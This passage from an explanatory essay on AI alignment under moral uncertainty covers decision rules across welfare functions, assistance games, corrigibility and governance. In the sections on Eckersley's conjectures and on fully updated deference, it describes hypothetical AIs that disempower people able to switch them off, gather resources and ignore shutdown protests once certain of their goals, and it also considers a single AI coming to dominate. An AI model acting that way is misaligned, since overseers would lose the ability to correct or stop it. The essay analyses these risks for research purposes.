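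Voting alone ignores how much is at stake under each candidate, which averaging was meant to take into account. Bargaining can partly account for the stakes, but its outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that parliaments and weighted combinations all contain some version of the problem of finding an exchange rate. Any fixed rate may also stop making sense as the world changes. Suppose designers combine total and average welfare so that the two matter equally for today's 8 billion people. If technology later allows a population of 800 billion, giving everyone one more unit of welfare raises the total part of the score by a hundred times as much as the average part, so the AI would in effect follow the total view.

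### Choosing without probabilities

The probabilities are also hard to defend, since no experiment can show that a curvature of 1 is morally correct. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes two rules for people who don't find any set of probabilities credible. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in each case is how far it falls short of the best option available in that case.

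Manski uses these rules for uncertainty about facts, such as which of two treatments works better, but a planner can also use them for uncertainty about which candidate welfare function is right. The table applies them this way to the three policies, using the equally distributed equivalent in thousands of dollars.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at θ = 0 | 50 | 40 | 42.5 |
| Value at θ = 1 | 30 | 40 | 40.6 |
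| Value at θ = 2 | 18 | 40 | 38.8 |
| Average value | 32.7 | 40 | 40.6 |
| Lowest value | 18 | 40 | 38.8 |
| Largest regret | 22 | 10 | 7.5 |

Maximin selects B, which is worth 40 thousand dollars per person whatever the curvature. But if only total consumption matters, choosing B over A gives up 10 thousand dollars per person. Minimax regret selects C, which never falls more than 7.5 thousand dollars per person short of the best policy.

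The choice of scale matters here as well. If each candidate's highest-ranked policy scores 100 and its lowest-ranked scores 0, C scores 25, 100 and 98, while A and B each score 0 under at least one candidate, so maximin also selects C. The two rules always agree on this scale, because regret is 100 minus the score.

Maximin can be so cautious that evidence makes no difference. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows everyone's welfare under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a proposed new policy, the planner knows only who would prefer it. Under maximin, the planner always keeps the current policy, however people vote. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the new one if the share of people who prefer it is larger than average welfare today. If average welfare is 0.4, 41 per cent support is enough. The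 threshold is lower when welfare is low because people with low welfare have a lot to gain and little to lose.

Economists have already applied minimax regret to a question of value. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treats both the correct climate model and the proper discount rate as unknown, and points to a fairly low rate of 2 per cent. This is encouraging, because people who disagree about what we owe future generations might still accept a policy that none of them considers a very large mistake. But a planner has to compare regrets across discount rates, and late damage counts for more at a low rate, so low rates may have more influence on the result.

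Minimax regret can also lead to a mixture of policies. Suppose a cautious reform would give people a welfare of between 4 and 6, and an ambitious one between 2 and 9. Under maximin, everyone gets the cautious reform. If everyone must have the same reform, minimax regret favors the ambitious one, because its largest possible regret is 4, compared with 5 for the cautious one. If different regions can have different reforms, five-ninths of the population gets the ambitious reform under Manski's formula, and the largest average regret falls to about 2.2.

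Using different welfare functions in different places could limit mistakes in the same way, and people could learn from comparing the results. But it would also mean treating similar people differently because of where they live. And it wouldn't help prevent extinction, since an AI that kills everyone in one region by releasing a virus will probably kill everyone else too.

### When the right candidate isn't on the list

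Both rules compare options only under the candidates someone has listed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a decision maker has to specify the possibilities in advance, and calls this fundamentally difficult, at least for human intelligence.

Small changes to the list can change the choice. Suppose the designers add a fourth candidate, which counts only the worst-off person. C's largest regret rises to 10, because Ana gets 30 instead of the 40 she would get under B, so B and C tie. If policy A then becomes unavailable, B's largest regret falls to 2.5 and the rule selects B, even though it would never have selected A, which had the largest regret of the three.

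In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) try to avoid a sharp division between candidates on the list and candidates off it by giving each one a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so a designer can take one candidate less seriously without taking another more seriously.

They propose that any sensible rule using these degrees should pass three tests:

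- If one option is at least as good as another in every possible case, and better in some, the rule never ranks it lower.
- Possibilities with a membership of 0 make no difference.
- If the rule picks an option that would be best under some candidate, it still picks an option that is best under that candidate when the candidate's membership rises.

Multiplying each regret by the candidate's degree of membership gives a version of minimax regret that passes all three. For example, if the designers lower the membership of *θ* = 0 from 1 to 0.1 in the original list of three, the choice changes from C to B. The regret from choosing B when only total consumption matters now counts as 1 instead of 10, which is below C's largest regret of 1.2.

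Maximin can fail the last two tests. Suppose the designers become less confident in *θ* = 0 and multiply its values by 0.1, which gives 5, 4 and 4.25. Each is now the lowest value for its policy, so weighted maximin selects A based on *θ* = 0 alone.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for the possibility that the truth is something nobody has listed. The designers can't score options under a welfare function they haven't listed, so they would have to set limits on how good or bad each option could be. That seems reasonable for a plan that leaves most of the world alone, but for an AI that can rebuild the economy, the limits would be so wide that they would rule out very little.

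### Leaving some comparisons open

All of these methods rank every pair of options, even pairs that people can't rank. Eckersley thinks an AI that makes important decisions about people's lives should sometimes be unable to rank two options. His argument starts from impossibility theorems like the one Arrhenius proved in population ethics.

The argument for the repugnant conclusion started with 10 billion people at a welfare of 10. The first step added 10 billion people at 2, and the second gave all 20 billion people a welfare of 6.5. Someone might accept that neither step makes the world worse, but still think the original world is better than the final one. These three judgements form a cycle, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of them.

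Eckersley first considers a partial ranking, which can treat two outcomes as incomparable. He proves that the AI must treat at least two pairs in the cycle as incomparable. If it leaves open only the comparison between the original world and the final one, its other two judgements still imply that the final world is better.

His other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Since every ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one judgement therefore has a one-third or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of *n* judgements that minimum falls to 1/*n*, so in a long chain of small steps the AI can be nearly sure about each one.

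An AI that can't rank its options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, or doing research to break the tie, but admits that none is ideal. If the AI can estimate how likely each action is to be best, it can take the most likely one when it leads the next by a set margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. This could work well for an AI that helps a hospital allocate scarce tests, because a doctor is usually available. It works less well when the doctor is as unsure as the AI about which of two patients to test. Doing nothing in that case can mean that both patients die.

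Incomplete rankings can also lead to bad sequences of choices. An AI that can't rank 10 billion people at welfare level 10 against 20 billion at 6.5 probably can't rank 10 billion at 9.9 against the 20 billion either. It might therefore approve a change from 10 billion at 10 to 20 billion at 6.5, and later a change to 10 billion at 9.9. The final world would be clearly worse than the original, even though the AI never chose an option it ranked below the alternative. An AI could avoid this by recording the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them.

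Eckersley also makes two conjectures about power. He expects powerful AIs that are certain of their open-ended goals to disempower other agents in almost all cases, and he expects AIs with uncertain goals to do so only when those agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could be important, because people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly every objective it might have. Energy and computers are also useful for almost any objective, so uncertain goals alone may not stop an AI from acquiring them.

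### Giving an AI a reason to accept correction

Uncertainty might be more useful if the AI believes that people know something it doesn't. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea as an "assistance game", in which the AI's only goal is to give a person what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The AI starts with a range of goals she might have and treats her actions as evidence about which one is hers.

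Suppose an AI thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI shows her the plan and she can switch it off, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, even though nobody has ordered it to obey.

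If she misjudges plans 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting alone. In this example, the AI gains from deferring as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Once it is 95 per cent sure the plan is good, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, and once it is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might be mistaken.

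It would be acceptable for an AI to stop deferring to people if its certainty about their goals were justified. But it stops when it has learned everything its model allows it to learn, even if the model is wrong. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Suppose all the goals the AI considers depend only on consumption and differ only in how much they penalise inequality. If people try to switch it off because it is abolishing elections, it can interpret this only as a mistake or as evidence about how much to penalise inequality. After enough observations, it will settle on the goal that best fits them and ignore further protests. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the range of goals an AI considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

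The designers could make the AI permanently doubt whether its list of possible goals is complete. It would then need a way to respond to commands that make no sense under any goal on the list. It could simply obey them, but its obedience would then come from a rule and no longer from the assistance game.

An assistance game with more than one person also needs a way to combine what they want. Eckersley adds that learning a goal from people doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems if the AI ends up with a complete ranking. He also worries that pooling the preferences of people alive today could make those people dictators over future generations.

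Other researchers have tried to make an AI accept correction without relying on its uncertainty. Nate Soares and colleagues studied ways to make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successors. Elliott Thornley has proposed training AIs to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later. Like Eckersley, he uses an incomplete ranking, but for a much narrower purpose.

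### Changes the AI should refuse

Growiec and Prettner want an AI that accepts corrections and updates its picture of human welfare as people learn more. They also want its goal to survive the AI's own improvements and resist changes that could turn out deadly. They point out that an AI may rewrite its own software or build a more powerful successor, and the rewritten AI or the successor could interpret the same goal differently.

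These demands can conflict. If an AI accepts every correction, whoever controls its updates controls the AI, so a government with that control could make it count only the welfare of the government's own citizens. If the AI refuses corrections that look bad, it has to judge them by its current goal, which may be the one that needs correcting. For example, an AI that maximised total consumption would reject a correction meant to make it care about inequality.

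A partial solution is to judge changes to an AI's goals by how people make them. Many countries make their constitutions harder to amend than ordinary laws, for instance by requiring large majorities or two separate votes. An AI could accept a new goal only after a delay and with the approval of several independent bodies. This would stop hasty changes and many attempts to seize power, but a large majority can still be wrong, and a slow procedure could block an urgent repair. The AI would also have to care about following the procedure honestly, not just about getting the required signatures.

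### Standards for particular jobs

An AI with a limited job may not need a welfare function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Following them requires far less information than working out what every driver and pedestrian wants and finding the best compromise.

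Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think feedback training already works partly in this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, so developers learn about a standard for good answers but little about what the raters want from life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that maximising a single score can be reasonable in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

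The standard for a general assistant would be what a good assistant does. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents. A good assistant helps her understand the choice, but doesn't pretend to know which option is better or try to optimise her life. It also takes other people into account, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

Standards can also protect people whom a majority would ignore. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. If developers added up those answers, they would conclude that the model should write the stories. A standard that everyone affected agreed on might instead give copyright holders a veto.

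Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build an AI that impartially maximised everyone's welfare. Planning a whole economy takes an enormous amount of computing, and the companies that could build such an AI answer to investors and governments. Trying to build it could also give its creators immense power over people who disagree with them. The argument about power seems stronger than the one about computing, because an AI wouldn't have to find the best possible plan to do better than people.

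Standards still conflict. An AI that gives medical advice may have to choose between keeping a patient's secret and warning someone the patient intends to hurt. Manski complains that philosophers often list several rights without saying which takes priority when they conflict, and a list of standards for an AI can have the same gap. Negotiation also favours people who can walk away. A company that owns most of the world's computers will get better terms than a poor country, and people who haven't been born yet can't negotiate at all.

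### Leaving distribution to law and markets

If each AI serves its own user, someone else has to deal with the effects on other people. In 2022, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguished direct alignment from social alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of the person or organisation operating it, and socially aligned if it also takes proper account of its effects on others. An AI that sets rents for a landlord may be directly aligned with him while making his tenants poorer.

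Better engineering can help with direct alignment, but the landlord's interests conflict with his tenants' no matter how well the AI works. Korinek and Balwit give governance a central role in social alignment, through rules for the people who build and operate AI and new rules for the systems themselves. Parliament could limit rent increases, tax the landlord and pay the tenants a benefit. Nobody would have to put a value for inequality aversion into the AI, and voters could change the tax if they disliked the results.

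This is roughly how societies handle distribution now, and its great advantage is letting people correct mistakes. But it depends on governments staying in control. In a fully automated economy, markets would pay people mainly for what they own, so anyone without property would depend on public payments funded by taxes. Owners would have much more to spend on influencing decisions about those payments, and workers would lose the power to strike.

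Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a world of many separate AIs would last. They expect one system eventually to dominate, because software is easy to copy and an AI with a small lead could use more computers and improve itself faster. They think people would keep little influence or access to resources even if several AIs stayed equally powerful for a long time. If they are right, leaving distribution to law works only until AIs make the laws, and then the problem of choosing a welfare function returns. Their forecast is uncertain, though, and competition law and limits on computing power might prevent one system from dominating.

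### What companies tell their models

AI companies publish guidelines for their models without specifying a welfare function. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to spread their confidence across different ethical views rather than adopt one fixed framework. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but should act conventionally by default. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to put supporting human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

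OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more emphasis on neutrality. When people disagree on a question, a model should describe the significant views fairly, and it shouldn't pursue its own agenda.

These instructions seem sensible for systems that answer questions and carry out tasks for users. They don't specify how a model uncertain between total and average welfare should choose a population policy, and averaging, minimax regret and asking for help could all lead to different choices. A trained model also may not follow the instructions in situations unlike those in its training.

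### Choices that come first

Baum argues that before an AI can act on society's ethical views, its designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. His objection applies to most of these approaches. To average over candidate welfare functions, someone has to choose the candidates and give them probabilities. An assistance game needs a list of people to assist, and negotiated standards need a list of negotiators and a rule for when they have agreed. Asking people how to combine their views doesn't remove the problem because, as Manski notes, they may disagree about that too.

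The objection is weaker when the choices are small and people can change them. A city that invites the wrong groups to discuss rules for self-driving cars can invite others next year. But if the first choice determines who may take part in every later choice, the people left out have no way to correct it.
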